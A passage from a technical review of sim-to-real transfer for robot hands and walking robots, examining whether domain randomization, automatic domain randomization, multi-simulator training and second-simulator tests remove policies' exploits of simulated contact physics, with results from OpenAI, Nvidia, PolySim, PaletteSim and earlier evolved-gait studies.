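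How a grasp looks is weak evidence of whether it exploits the simulator, as with gaits. A pinch that used MuJoCo's creep to turn the block would look like an ordinary pinch in a photograph.

The researchers also tried a sphere, but the hand managed only a few rotations in a row. They suggest this may be because they hadn't randomized any of MuJoCo's parameters for rolling, or because rolling objects are more sensitive to details such as screw holes. If the first explanation is right, the policy had come to rely on one fixed value of rolling resistance, and varying the ordinary friction coefficient hadn't protected it. That would fit the theory that randomization mainly protects against errors in the quantities it varies. But the researchers describe the experiment as brief and didn't test either explanation.

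### Letting the training program choose the ranges

OpenAI had spent months manually tuning the randomization ranges for the block task. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) replaced this with automatic domain randomization (ADR). Training starts in a single simulated environment based on measurements of the real hand, so every range initially has zero width. In some episodes, the program sets one parameter to the upper or lower end of its current range and draws the others randomly from theirs. Once it has 240 results for that end, it averages the number of targets reached. If the average is 20 or more, the program moves that end outward by a small step. If the average is 10 or less, the program moves it back inward.

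Starting with easy conditions speeds up learning. When the researchers trained policies from scratch on fixed ranges that ADR had found, the policies learned more slowly than under ADR, and slowest on the widest ranges.

At the start of ADR training, an exploit should have the same advantage as in training without randomization, because every episode has the same physics. As the ranges widen, if an exploit works only near the starting values, scores should fall at the ends of the ranges, and the ranges should stop growing until the policy learns a better behavior. An exploit that works at every setting should not slow the expansion.

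The researchers summarize the amount of randomization as an entropy:

H = (1/d) Σ log(hᵢ − lᵢ)

Here d is the number of parameters, and lᵢ and hᵢ are the lower and upper ends of the range for parameter i, in ADR's internal units. The table below lists e^H, the geometric mean of the range widths, which is easier to interpret than H. The ADR rows from small to large come from successive stages of one training run. The XL and XXL policies come from much longer runs with more computing power. The simulated scores come from 500 trials per policy under the hand-tuned randomization of 2018, and the real scores from ten trials per policy.

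| Policy | Average range width | Simulated mean (median) | Real mean (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, original trials | – | 43.4 (50) | 18.8 (13) |
| 2018 policy, rerun in 2019 | – | 33.8 (50) | 4.0 (2) |
| Hand-tuned ranges, newly trained | at most 0.71 | 42.5 (50) | 2.7 (1) |
| ADR, small | 0.41 | 21.0 (15) | 1.4 (0.5) |
| ADR, medium | 0.87 | 34.4 (50) | 3.2 (2) |
| ADR, large | 1.13 | 40.5 (50) | 13.3 (11.5) |
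| ADR, XL | 1.36 | 45.0 (50) | 16.0 (12.5) |
| ADR, XXL | 1.48 | 46.7 (50) | 32.0 (42) |

The fairest comparison is between the newly trained policy with hand-tuned ranges and the large ADR policy, which had the same training time and learning settings. ADR raised the median on the real robot from 1 to 11.5, but it used both wider ranges and a different set of randomized effects, so the result doesn't show which change helped.

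One added effect was an untrained neural network with new random weights in each episode. It altered the motor commands and pushed on the object, and ADR adjusted how strongly it did so. Its pushes depended on the positions of the fingers and the object, so they resembled contact artifacts more than plain noise does. Akkaya and colleagues found that random networks gave better transfer to other simulated settings than adversaries trained to make the policy fail, and attributed this to the greater variety of disturbances from the random networks. This is some evidence against the view, mentioned earlier, that a purely random adversary yields a less robust policy.

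### The same policy on a changed hand

The 2018 policy's median on the physical hand fell from 13 to 2 when OpenAI ran it again. By then, the engineers had extended the rubber on the fingertips to improve grip, changed how they set the motors' torque limits and upgraded the parts that tension the tendons. They had also changed the simulator, although the policy's simulated median was still 50.

This result shows why a policy's real-world score doesn't measure how many simulator exploits it uses. Both sets of trials used the same policy, so it relied on the same simulator artifacts, if any. Its score still fell by more than half because the hardware had changed.

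Zhang, Plappert and Zaremba (2020), in *Predicting Sim-to-Real Transfer of RL Policies with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, found a similar spread with a single Rubik's cube policy. Its average score ranged from 4.3 to 20.3 across eight setups, which used three hands with varying wear and calibration error. The scores of the XL and XXL block policies don't differ by much more than that, so hardware condition could account for part of the difference.

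Simulated scores also ranked the policies poorly. Six of the policies tested in 2019 had a simulated median of 50, but their medians on the real hand ranged from 1 to 42. Trials stopped at 50 targets, which hides some differences among good policies. The means are less affected by that limit, but they also gave the wrong order for two of the policies. The policy with hand-tuned ranges had a slightly higher mean than the large ADR policy in randomized MuJoCo, but its mean on the real hand was only about a fifth as high.

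More randomization doesn't guarantee a better ranking or a better policy either. In one training run that Zhang and colleagues examined, the average score on the hand fell from 3.15 to 2.55 between two checkpoints while the randomization ranges kept widening. In another, it fell from 3.75 to 3.70. These differences are within the noise, but they show that the large gains in the OpenAI table don't necessarily continue as ranges widen.

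The researchers propose a different way to choose a policy. They train a second network in the same randomized simulations to predict how the hand and block will move after each command, then measure how well it predicts about 500 recorded runs of the real hand. If it predicts them badly, the simulations probably didn't prepare the policy for the real hand. This measure tracked real performance better than the width of the randomization ranges did, and it needs no new trials on the hand for each policy. But it can't identify the cause of bad predictions, because wrong friction, slack tendons and false contact forces would all make them worse.

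Improving the simulator's joint model helped a great deal, without any change to the contact model. Akkaya and colleagues added some of the missing tendons to the simulated fingers and refitted the joints. On a simplified Rubik's cube with only two turning faces, the median number of face rotations over ten trials on the real hand rose from 5 for a policy trained in the old simulator to 15.5 for one trained in the new simulator.

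### A useful contact error in the Rubik's cube

The Rubik's cube was also hard to simulate. A real one has 26 small pieces that press on each other, bend slightly and snap into line. OpenAI modeled the pieces as rigid bodies with beveled edges and let contact forces and friction hold the faces together. The researchers tried adding springs to represent the cube's elasticity but found them unnecessary, because MuJoCo already lets bodies overlap slightly under pressure, which produced similar behavior.

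The overlap between the cube's simulated pieces stands in for real bending, though it is in one sense a contact artifact, since solid pieces of plastic don't overlap. If someone made the simulated contacts perfectly hard, the cube might jam, and a policy with a sound way of turning its faces would lose reward. The correction test would then wrongly label that policy an exploit. Before applying the test, a researcher has to check that the correction brings the simulator closer to the real object.

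For this task, OpenAI also randomized contact more thoroughly, varying the two MuJoCo settings that control how contacts soften under load, along with sliding, spinning and rolling friction. This is close to what Jakobi advised, because changing the softness changes how fast a loaded fingertip creeps. A policy that relies on a particular rate of creep would do badly in many episodes, but one that relies only on some creep could still get it in all of them. The list of randomizations for the block task doesn't include the softness settings, so varying them can't explain the improvement in the block results.

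The time step also varied much more under ADR than it did in 2018. By the end of training on the block, the interval between commands ranged from 0.05 to 0.15 seconds. If each interval still contained ten physics steps, each step lasted 5 to 15 milliseconds. For a fingertip sliding at 10 centimeters per second with a friction coefficient of 1, the false gap would then range from 0.5 to 1.5 millimeters. The gap would never disappear, but a grasp that relied on its exact size would become unreliable.

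The researchers tested the Rubik's cube policies on a fixed sequence of 26 face rotations and 17 flips of the whole cube, 43 moves in all. Software worked out the moves, so the policy only had to carry them out. With the hand-tuned ranges, the hand completed an average of 1.8 moves. With the best ADR policy, it averaged 26.8 and finished the whole sequence in two of ten trials. That policy used a cube with sensors that reported the angles of its faces. When cameras supplied those angles instead, the average was 12.8, and the hand never finished the sequence.

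OpenAI trained the best policy over several months while also improving the simulator, the learning settings and the network, so the rise to 26.8 reflects all of these changes. There was no comparison policy with fixed contact softness, which would have been the most useful one for studying contact exploits.

The researchers also put a rubber glove on the hand, which changed its friction and shape, and the policy still flipped the cube and turned its faces. This suggests that the policy didn't depend on one exact kind of contact, but they didn't measure how much worse it performed with the glove on.

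### What the policy's memory contained

Both OpenAI systems used policies with memory. Andrychowicz and colleagues let their policy handle a simulated block for five seconds, then correctly predicted from the policy's internal state whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases. They had not explicitly trained the policy to store the block's size.

Akkaya and colleagues (2019) found that the accuracy of this prediction rose with the amount of randomization, from 68% for the small ADR policy to 83% for the XL one. They also showed that the policy used its memory. In simulation, its first flip of the Rubik's cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later flips, which settled at around 4 seconds. Flips slowed again when the researchers erased the memory partway through a trial.

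Memory also seems to matter on the real hand. The 2018 policy with memory reached a median of 13 targets, compared with 3.5 for a policy without it, although these trials took place at different times. Policies without memory often got stuck and ran out of time.

Adapting to a block's size is useful and is not an exploit. But the same ability could let a policy use an exploit only in the simulated conditions where it increases reward, as described earlier. The researchers tested the policy's memory for information about block size, mass, gravity and the time step, but did not look for behavior that appeared only under particular contact conditions.

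### Stuck blocks in a different simulator

Handa, Allshire and colleagues at Nvidia (2022) repeated the block task in *DeXtreme* with the cheaper, four-fingered Allegro Hand. They trained in Isaac Gym, which models contact differently from MuJoCo, and compared ADR with manually set ranges. ADR widened the range of the block's friction multiplier from 0.3–0.9 to 0.01–1.60, and also widened the ranges for delays and noise.

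Each policy ran ten times on each of three days, without OpenAI's limit of 50 targets. Over 30 trials each, the ADR policy reached a mean of 25 targets and a median of 17, while the policy with hand-set ranges reached a mean of 12 and a median of 10. A few very long trials, including one of 112 targets, account for much of the difference in means. The daily medians overlapped, at 12 to 20.5 for ADR and 9.5 to 14.5 for the hand-set ranges. The experiment included no policy trained without randomization, so it can't show what randomization as a whole changed.

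Policies trained with hand-set ranges sometimes got the block stuck in a position and couldn't free it, while ADR policies could get out of such positions. The scores don't capture this difference. Getting stuck is the most exploit-like behavior in the research on robot hands. A stuck block is what one would expect if a policy had learned to rely on fingertips creeping or slipping in simulation, because pressing the same way on the real hand wouldn't move the block.

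Ordinary friction could explain it equally well. Handa and colleagues had put grippy tape on the palm for another project, and it stopped the block from sliding and made the fingers push aggressively when the block was stuck. They removed the tape. They attribute ADR's advantage to more varied training and didn't try to reproduce the stuck positions with corrected contact. That would have been difficult, because when they loaded recorded positions from the real hand into the simulator, small errors in the block's estimated position sometimes made it overlap with the fingers. For the same reason, they couldn't easily calibrate the block's physical parameters.

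The OpenAI researchers also noticed that policies from different training runs could do equally well in simulation but very differently on the real hand, even with identical randomization ranges. They suspect that many policies fit the randomized simulations equally well. Some could contain exploits that work at every setting, while others might tolerate motor lag better. The researchers present this as an observation from practice, without a controlled experiment.

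The best policy with hand-set ranges looked more natural than the ADR policy but was less successful. It moved slightly more smoothly, while the ADR policy tended to cage the block with its fingers and hide it from the cameras. This result suggests that randomization can make behavior look less human, although the OpenAI grasps may suggest the opposite.

### In-hand manipulation in 2025 and 2026

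Researchers still use randomization widely, but most now combine it with careful measurement or data from the real hand. *DextrAH-RGB* (Singh, Allshire and colleagues, 2024) simplified ADR for grasping by widening all ranges together toward preset limits. *WM-Craftnet* (2026) first matched the simulated joints to the real ones, with an average tracking error below 0.2 degrees, and then randomized friction and joint gains to cover the remaining differences. *DexMimicAnything* (2026) lists a range of 0.2 to 1.0 for the hand's friction.

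A paper can list randomization ranges that its training never used. *Aero Hand Open* (2026), which describes a tendon-driven hand, reports that the training program drew random values for a cube's friction and mass but overwrote both before updating the simulation. The policies therefore trained with a fixed friction of 0.3 and a fixed mass of 69.2 grams, and the paper removed both quantities from its list of randomizations. Similar mistakes in other papers would be hard to notice from their published tables.

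The recent comparisons with and without randomization provide little evidence about contact. *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation* (2026) randomly froze three joints at a time during training, for up to ten control steps. Of all the measures tested for improving transfer, this had the largest effect. Freezing joints imitates slow motors, backlash and missed commands, which were the main problems seen on the real hand. This agrees with the 2018 result, in which leaving out backlash and delays did as much harm as leaving out all physics randomization. *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026) also compares training with and without randomization, but it tests the policies on hands of other designs, so it measures how well they tolerate a different body.

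Other researchers leave less of the task to the simulator. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Skills from Imperfect Simulations* (2025), a policy for fastening nuts and driving screws learned only its finger motions in a simplified simulation. A person then used those motions to operate the real robot, and a new policy learned from the recordings. In *ReDex* (2026), people physically correct individual fingers while a simulation-trained policy runs on the real hand. Like the adaptation trials on the Laikago, both methods could remove exploits along with failures caused by motors or wear, so we couldn't tell from their success how many exploits the original policy had.

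Few researchers check simulated grasps for impossible contact. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, examines methods that train a robot hand to copy a recorded human motion. Where these methods deal with fingers passing into objects, they do so in the recording before training and don't measure it again in the trained policy. One method, ManipTrans, sets friction higher than its real value instead of modeling how skin deforms. The survey recommends reporting the maximum penetration and the share of frames in which it exceeds 2 millimeters, as is done for another method, TopoRetarget. Researchers could compute both numbers for policies trained with and without randomization. Penetration alone doesn't prove an exploit, but a large difference would show them which grasps to put through the correction test.

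## Does training in several simulators at once remove more?

Training in several simulators at once varies the contact rules that dynamics randomization leaves fixed. An exploit that depends on how one engine pushes overlapping bodies apart should therefore earn less reward if the other engines do it differently.

### Walking gaits evolved in several engines

Boeing, whose thesis compared physics engines, later tested this idea on two-legged robots. He had in mind an exploit that he describes as common in evolved bipeds, in which a gait drives a foot deep into the floor and the engine throws the robot forward or upward as it corrects the overlap. Engines correct overlaps with different algorithms, so he thought it very unlikely that one gait's exploit would work in all of them.

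He started with a single simulator, Dynamechs, which models robots in unusual detail. Each gait took more than a week to evolve on five PCs. Only two of the four gaits worked on the real robot, a small humanoid called Andy. Using the best gait, Andy averaged 4.1 steps before falling.

The main comparison used its successor, Andy 2, which is about 35 centimeters tall, weighs 700 grams and has five joints in each leg. Each run evolved a population of 100 controllers for 500 generations. The raw score depended on distance, speed, posture and where the feet landed. In a multi-engine run, every controller had to walk in each engine (four of them in the run that Boeing plots). Gaits in Novodex, an early version of PhysX, consistently scored higher than gaits in ODE, so he rescaled the scores before adding them up:

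F = Σ (fᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ

Here fᵢ is the controller's raw score in engine i, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in that engine in the previous generation. A controller that fell over in any engine got a total score of zero, well below the leaders' scores.

This rule is stricter than a plain average because a gait that flies forward in one engine and falls in another can't win. But a gait that exploits one engine can still win if it shuffles along in the others. For example, a gait that scores five standard deviations above the mean in one engine and exactly average in the other three has a total of 5, which beats the total of 4 for a sound gait that scores one standard deviation above the mean in all four.

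Boeing ran eight single-engine gaits and eight multi-engine gaits on the robot and stopped counting at ten steps. All eight multi-engine gaits walked, and six did about as well as a gait designed by hand. Only one single-engine gait walked. It came from ODE, but a second gait from ODE failed. Another single-engine gait sometimes took half a step, which Boeing attributed to luck. The difference between the two groups is too large to be due to chance.

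It's much less clear that the engines' different contact rules were responsible. Boeing took a gait developed in one engine and ran it in another with the same configuration. The simulated robot walked steadily in the first engine, but in the second it rocked from side to side on the spot and fell after about five seconds. The real robot attempted a step and fell. Boeing concluded that such gaits depend on features of one engine, but he didn't trace any of them to a specific fault, such as a foot sinking into the floor. The real robot's plastic links also flex a good deal, which alone could have made it fall if the gait had little margin for error.

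He also didn't evolve gaits in one engine with randomized masses and friction, so we can't tell whether using different engines did more than ordinary randomization would have. The multi-engine runs also used more computing, about four and a half times as much with five engines as with one. In *Leveraging multiple simulators for crossing the reality gap*, a conference paper on the method, Boeing and Bräunl (2012) credited the range of variation that several simulators provide. That variation could protect a gait against errors in the simulated masses and motors as well as in the contact forces.

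In one of the successful multi-engine gaits, the robot dragged its left foot in circular twists and scraped its right foot along the floor. The real robot walked this way too, although someone looking for exploits of simulated friction would probably have flagged the gait.

Testing in more engines can miss an error that they all share. Boeing's second robot was an underwater vehicle that had to follow a swimming pool wall. Some of his simulations applied drag directly to the hull, while others modeled the water as particles. He reports that controllers evolved with one water model performed adequately in other engines with the same model, but failed in the pool. A controller evolved with both models followed the wall in five trials, apart from one interruption caused by faulty sonar readings. Adding a different model of the physics evidently helped more than adding engines.

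### Ten versions of one engine

Mordatch, Lowrey and Todorov (2015) got a similar improvement without a second engine in *Ensemble-CIO*. Their ensemble consists of ten variants of one MuJoCo model of Darwin-OP, a 2.8-kilogram humanoid. The variants differ in the masses of the limbs, the limbs' centers of mass, and the points where the body can touch the ground, which shift by about 5 millimeters. The friction coefficient (0.75) and the motor settings are the same in every variant.

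The method plans a motion in advance instead of training a policy. The optimizer finds a motion for each of the ten variants and penalizes differences between their joint targets. The averaged targets are meant to work for all ten variants, and the researchers play them back on the robot.

They tested walking forward, walking sideways and turning. They compared plans made with one model to plans made with ten variants, and simple joint control with and without an additional feedback rule. They ran 20 trials of every combination, 240 in total, and a trial only had to end without a fall to count as a success. Plans from ten variants with the additional feedback did best, succeeding in 90% of trials for walking forward, 95% for walking sideways and 80% for turning.

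Plans from a single model often kept the robot upright under simple joint control, but its feet slipped and it stayed in place. The same foot movements were supposed to carry it forward in MuJoCo. This looks like an exploit of simulated friction. Mordatch and colleagues suggest that either the friction coefficient was wrong or the plans relied too heavily on friction. They could have distinguished these explanations from a contact artifact by replaying the plans in MuJoCo, first with lower friction and then with corrected contact.

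With the single-model plan, the robot landed on its heel, rolled its weight forward to the toe and swung the other foot very close to the ground. With the ten-variant plan, it put its foot down flat, lifted it higher and took more, smaller steps. A foot that might touch the ground 5 millimeters early has to clear it by a wider margin. Sliding in place therefore became much less common, even though the researchers had not varied friction or the contact law. Boeing's gaits may have improved for similar reasons.

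### Three simulators in one training run

Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *PolySim*, brought multi-simulator training to modern reinforcement learning. They trained policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid to copy 14 reference motions, using Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and the newer simulator Genesis at the same time. Every policy update uses experience from all the simulators. The software matches friction, contact settings, motor gains and the time step as closely as it can, so the remaining differences come mostly from the solvers and integrators.

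The researchers then ran the policies in MuJoCo, which they had kept out of training. To isolate the effect of the simulators, they used no parameter randomization. An attempt failed if the average position error of the body parts ever exceeded half a meter. These are the success rates:

| Trained in | Isaac Gym | Isaac Sim | MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis | 4.3% | 72.1% | 12.1% |
| Isaac Gym | 100% | 32.1% | 50.0% |
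| Isaac Sim | 14.3% | 95.7% | 3.6% |
| Isaac Sim and Genesis | 40.0% | 100% | 10.0% |
| All three | 92.9% | 100% | 56.4% |

The gain of 52.8 percentage points in MuJoCo reported in the paper's abstract compares training in all three simulators with training in Isaac Sim alone, the weakest of the three. The gain over Isaac Gym alone is 6.4 points, less than one motion out of 14. Training in Isaac Sim and Genesis together gave 10% success, slightly worse than Genesis alone. So adding a second simulator didn't reliably help in MuJoCo, and much of the three-simulator policies' success there may come from training in Isaac Gym.

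Even the 6.4 points may have nothing to do with exploits. Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim are both Nvidia simulators built on versions of PhysX, yet policies moved between them succeeded in only 32% of attempts in one direction and 14% in the other. The basic contact laws of such closely related simulators shouldn't differ enough to cause this. Differences in settings or in the robot model are at least as likely a cause, and they can have large effects. For example, *SKooP* (2026), a paper on legged robots, reports that Isaac Gym by default gives motor rotors zero inertia, and that this value causes failure in MuJoCo. A policy that falls in MuJoCo for such a reason may have been using realistic contact forces.

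One of PolySim's better results also doesn't fit the idea that adding a second simulator removed an exploit. When Lei and colleagues trained policies in Genesis as well as Isaac Gym, the policies' average position error in Isaac Gym fell from 140 to 109 millimeters. If the added training had removed an exploit that helped the policies in Isaac Gym, their error there should have risen. The researchers think the second simulator kept the policies from overfitting and led to smoother control.

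Someone could test whether any of the single-simulator policies contained exploits by rerunning them with the suspected contact artifact corrected, as Zhou and colleagues did with their recorded episodes. If a policy trained in Isaac Sim still tracked the motion after the correction, that artifact couldn't explain its failure in MuJoCo.

PolySim compares training in several simulators with parameter randomization, but only for one motion, called Kobe. Policies trained with randomized parameters in either Isaac Gym or Isaac Sim succeeded in 10% of attempts in MuJoCo. Training in both simulators together also gave 10%, and adding Genesis raised the rate to 100%. This is the best evidence in the paper that a different engine can do something randomization can't. But the improvement came only when Genesis was added, and the comparison has no policy trained in Genesis alone with randomized parameters,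 which might have done as well. One motion is also weak evidence, since the three-simulator policies failed 44% of the time across all 14 motions.

Training in the simulators one after another didn't work nearly as well. On five motions, Lei and colleagues trained policies in sequences of two or three simulators, in different orders. Compared with training in one simulator, success in simulators outside the sequence rose by only 3.5% in Isaac Sim and 4.9% in Genesis, and it fell in Isaac Gym and MuJoCo. Adding a third simulator sometimes made policies worse even in simulators they had trained in. The researchers blame forgetting. Once training moves to the second simulator, failing in the first no longer lowers the policy's reward, so an exploit that raises reward only in the second can take over.

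Parallel training avoids this and adds little time compared with training in the slowest simulator alone. An iteration with all three simulators took 5.0 seconds, compared with 4.7 for Genesis alone and 2.1 for Isaac Gym alone.

The researchers ran policies from several simulator combinations on a real G1 and report that all of them worked without further training. But they had also trained these policies with parameter randomization, and they didn't run a single-simulator policy on the robot for comparison, so the demonstration doesn't show whether the extra simulators helped.

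### Which exploits survive an average over engines

The earlier friction example also applies to engines. Suppose training weights three engines equally. A sound gait scores 8 in each, while an exploit scores 12 in any engine where it works and 2 in the others. The middle column below gives the average score, which this training maximizes. The last column gives the score if training counted only the worst engine.

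| Behavior | Average over three engines | Worst engine |
|---|---|---|
| Sound gait | 8 | 8 |
| Exploit that works in one engine | 5.33 | 2 |
| Exploit that works in two engines | 8.67 | 2 |
| Exploit that works in all three | 12 | 12 |
| Policy that recognizes the engine and uses the exploit in one | 9.33 | 8 |

Averaging rewards across the engines removes the exploit that works in one engine but leaves the one that works in two. With these rewards, an exploit survives if it works in more than 60% of the engines, the same threshold as for friction values. That means it has to work in both engines if there are two, or in at least three if there are four.

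The engines also have to differ in the flaw that a policy exploits. Two of PolySim's three simulators use PhysX. If a gait gained extra grip from a flaw that both versions share, it would work in two engines, and averaging would keep it. Matching the engines' settings could also preserve exploits. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists the time step, collision geometry, solver tolerance and contact softness as the factors that determine which artifacts a policy can find. Lei and colleagues had good reason to match such settings, because otherwise nobody could tell what the engines themselves contributed. But a developer who mainly wants to remove exploits might do better to let the time steps differ.

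A policy that can tell the engines apart keeps even the exploit that works in only one. It uses the exploit there and walks without it in the other two, for an average of (12 + 8 + 8)/3 = 9.33. It could recognize the engine by remembering how far a loaded foot creeps or what its joint sensors measure on landing. Boeing's controllers had little chance of doing this because they repeated a pattern of joint movements and adjusted it only for the tilt of the torso. Modern policies with memory have more information for identifying the engine.

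Scoring each policy by its result in its worst engine would remove the exploits that work in only one or two engines. The policy that recognizes which engine it is in would only tie with the sound gait, as it did when training counted only the worst friction values.

The drawback is that one inaccurate engine can then rule out a good gait. Around generation 350 of one of Boeing's runs, the best gait's scores rose in three engines and fell in the fourth. He points out that the fourth engine might have been wrong, the other three might have shared an assumption, for instance about collision detection, or both might have been true. He could not tell which without trying the gait on the robot.

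### What PolySim's theorem assumes

Lei and colleagues also offer a proof that a mixture of simulators has a smaller reality gap than any single one. They define a simulator's gap as the largest difference, over all policies, between a policy's return in that simulator and its return in reality. They first show that

gap ≤ γLΔ/(1 − γ)

Here γ is the discount for later rewards, and L measures how sharply future reward in reality can change when the robot's state changes slightly. Δ is the largest distance between the simulator's next state and the real one, over all states and actions. The proof assumes that some weighted mixture of the simulators has a smaller Δ than any single simulator, so that mixture has a smaller bound.

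The result depends almost entirely on that assumption. In the theorem, a mixture follows one simulator or another at random at each step, rather than averaging their motions. This makes it less obvious that mixing simulators would bring training closer to reality, though it seems natural when the paper pictures reality as a point somewhere between them.

In the experiments by Collins and colleagues, the pushed cube went 1.65 centimeters too far in MuJoCo and stopped 1.05 centimeters short in one of V-REP's versions of Bullet. If training picks one of these results at random with equal odds, it is off by 1.35 centimeters on average, which is worse than using that version of Bullet every time. In any single situation where the engines and reality each produce one definite result, the mixture's error is the weighted average of the engines' errors, so it can't be smaller than the best engine's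 error.

A mixture's largest error can still be smaller than either engine's if the engines go wrong in different situations. Suppose one engine is off by 2 centimeters in hard landings and exact when a foot slides, and another is the reverse. An equal mixture is off by 1 centimeter in both situations. An engine with too much diagonal grip and an engine whose feet creep could well differ in this way. But if both engines are off by 2 centimeters in hard landings, no mixture of them reduces that error. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee against errors that the engines share, which is where a simulator ensemble would benefit most from one.

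PolySim's training also differs from the theorem in two ways. The proof uses the best possible weights, and choosing those would require measurements of the real robot. The proof also allows the simulator to change at every step, but in PolySim each simulated robot stays in one engine, which gives a policy time to recognize that engine.

### Blending the engines' contact responses

In the most recent work, *PaletteSim*, Son, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that each PolySim episode follows one engine's contact model, so switching engines doesn't help if none of them matches the real contact between foot and ground. They trained one neural network on 251,000 simulated trajectories to imitate MuJoCo, PhysX, PyBullet and RaiSim. Standard equations compute how the bodies would move without contact, and the network predicts how contacts and joint limits change that motion.

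Two extra input numbers control the style of contact. During training, each engine has its own quarter of the plane these numbers span, so values near the borders can produce contact responses between those of the engines. For the pushed cube, the average of the two engines' distances would be only 0.3 centimeters from the real result. Blending would not correct the cube's tipping, because both engines wrongly tipped it over.

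In one recorded toss of a real box, the best prediction across the four engines and all the masses tried missed the landing point by 7.0 millimeters. PaletteSim missed by 0.10 millimeters after the researchers fitted the two numbers. The typical benefit is smaller. On recordings held back from the fitting, adjusting the two numbers freely reduced the prediction error score by 8.1% for box tosses and 20.4% for a walking G1, compared with the best setting that represents a single engine. These results still support the view that real contact can behave in a way that falls between the engines and that switching among them never reproduces.

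Son and colleagues also ran the hardware comparison that PolySim lacked. They trained one G1 walking policy in PaletteSim, drawing new values of the two numbers for each episode, and another in a version of MuJoCo that runs on graphics processors. Both policies had the same reward, network and randomization of physical parameters. On the real robot, the PaletteSim policy's average position error relative to the commanded path was 25.9% lower across 16 settings.

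This comparison is better evidence for multi-engine training than a demonstration without a control, but it measures how accurately the robot follows a path, not whether the MuJoCo policy contained an exploit. The two policies also differed in the type of simulator they trained in, one a neural network and the other a conventional engine, as well as in the variety of contact they experienced. Training a third policy in PaletteSim with the two numbers fixed at MuJoCo's setting would show how much the variety contributed.

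A learned simulator can also have artifacts of its own. In tests with robots on rough ground, the version of PaletteSim used for training policies deviated from the engines' trajectories by an average of 17.5 centimeters over the first 1.2 seconds. That error may include contact forces that none of the four engines would produce, and a policy could learn to exploit them. PaletteSim also can't reproduce effects that all four engines leave out, such as bending bodies and slack in the motors, regardless of how the two numbers are set.

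## How well does a test in a second simulator predict failure on the robot?

Using a second engine only to test the finished policy takes fewer resources than using it throughout training. Two rates describe how well such a test classifies policies. The test rejects some share of the policies that would fail on the robot, which is its catch rate, and some share of the policies that would work, which is its false alarm rate. Neither rate separates failures by cause, so a test could catch most badly balanced gaits and still pass every contact exploit.

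### Ten kicks on a small humanoid

In 2016, Eaton, in *Bridging the Reality Gap*, reported results that allow a rough count. He evolved ball kicks for the Nao, a humanoid 58 centimeters tall, in V-REP with the Bullet engine. He then replayed them in Webots, an older robot simulator that uses ODE. Each kick consists of four postures, with an angle for each of 24 joints, and the times for moving between them. Evolution maximized

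f = 100 · t · (1 + d)

Here t is the number of seconds the robot stays upright, up to five, and d is how far the ball travels forward.

To check the method, Eaton picked ten kicks at random from one evolutionary run. All had been the best of their generation and scored around 3,000 in V-REP. He ran each of them in Webots and then on the robot:

| Result in Webots | Kicks | Result on the Nao |
|---|---|---|
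| Stable | 5 | 4 stable kicks, 1 failure |
| Fell in one trial or was clearly unsteady | 3 | 2 falls, 1 effective but unsteady kick |
| Unstable every time | 2 | 2 falls |

Suppose the developer rejects every kick that wasn't stable in Webots, and counts the unsteady kick as a success on the robot. The test then rejects four of the five kicks that failed on the robot and one of the five that worked. That is a catch rate of 80%, but with only five failures the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 99%. The result could also be luck, because a random choice of five kicks would include at least four of the five failures about one time in ten (26 of the 252 possible choices). If the unsteady kick counts as a failure instead, the test rejects five of the six kicks that failed and none that worked, which a random choice would match only one time in 42.

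A more lenient rule, rejecting only the two kicks that were unstable every time, would have avoided all false alarms but let three of the five failures reach the robot.

The real uncertainty is larger than the interval indicates. All ten kicks came from one run, and Eaton's algorithm copied the best kick of each generation unchanged into the next, so some of the ten may have been closely related. He also slowed the motions on the real Nao to protect it and found that slower motions were more likely to transfer, so some of the kicks that passed in Webots might have failed on the robot at full speed.

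None of the failures was shown to be an exploit. Eaton says V-REP's model of the Nao was known to have the center of mass of some parts in the wrong place. That is a serious error for a robot kicking on one leg, and a robot using a kick tuned to it could fall over in Webots even if the contact forces were correct. Bullet and ODE also both use the linear friction model, so a kick that relied on its extra diagonal grip could have passed the test in Webots, although Eaton expected two simulators to rarely share a weakness.

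### The best gaits in simulation transfer worst

A pass in the second simulator is also weaker evidence that a policy will work on the robot when more of the policies tested are bad. In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) measured how well gaits evolved in simulation transferred to a four-legged robot with eight motors, built from a hobby kit and simulated in Bullet. All the gaits used the same formula, with one adjustable number for the legs' resting angle and another for how far they swing. In each of ten runs, the researchers evolved these numbers in simulation and tried the best gait on the robot. The gaits covered an average of 1,294 millimeters in ten seconds in simulation but only 411 on the robot.

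The researchers consider 900 millimeters a good distance, comparable to that of a hand-tuned gait. The ten gaits covered 4,110 millimeters in total, less than five gaits would cover at 900 millimeters each, so at least six must have fallen short.

If b is the share of policies that would fail on the robot, c the catch rate and a the false alarm rate, then among the policies that pass the test, the share that fail on the robot is

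b(1 − c) / [b(1 − c) + (1 − b)(1 − a)]

With Eaton's rough figures of c = 0.8 and a = 0.2, this gives:

| Policies that would fail on the robot | Passed policies that fail | Rejected policies that would have worked |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 69% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 90% | 69% | 3% |

The same test is therefore nearly useless as a safety check for a developer whose simulator rarely produces a policy that works on the robot. Retraining until a policy passes doesn't help, because that policy still has a 69% chance of failing on the robot.

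Mouret and colleagues then mapped every combination of the two numbers, using 5,500 runs in simulation and 5,500 on the robot. The simulated map has four peaks where the robot travels far, but the real one seems to have only one important peak. The two maps agree around one peak, where many gaits exceed 900 millimeters in both and look alike. In the top left corner of the map, gaits travel far in simulation but not nearly as far on the real robot. The researchers mainly blame contact models that can't reproduce slipping accurately, along with fast, unstable gaits that magnify small errors. They didn't correct the simulated contact and rerun those gaits, so the corner is exploit-like.

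Their remedy is to let the robot itself grade the simulator. A transferability function gives each gait a score for how well its simulated motion matches its real one. Measuring this for every gait would take thousands of trials, so the researchers estimate it from about ten. They describe each gait by three features of its simulated behavior: the distance covered, the average height of the robot's center and the final heading. For a gait that has not been on the robot, the estimate is a weighted average

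T(x) = Σ wᵢTᵢ / Σ wᵢ

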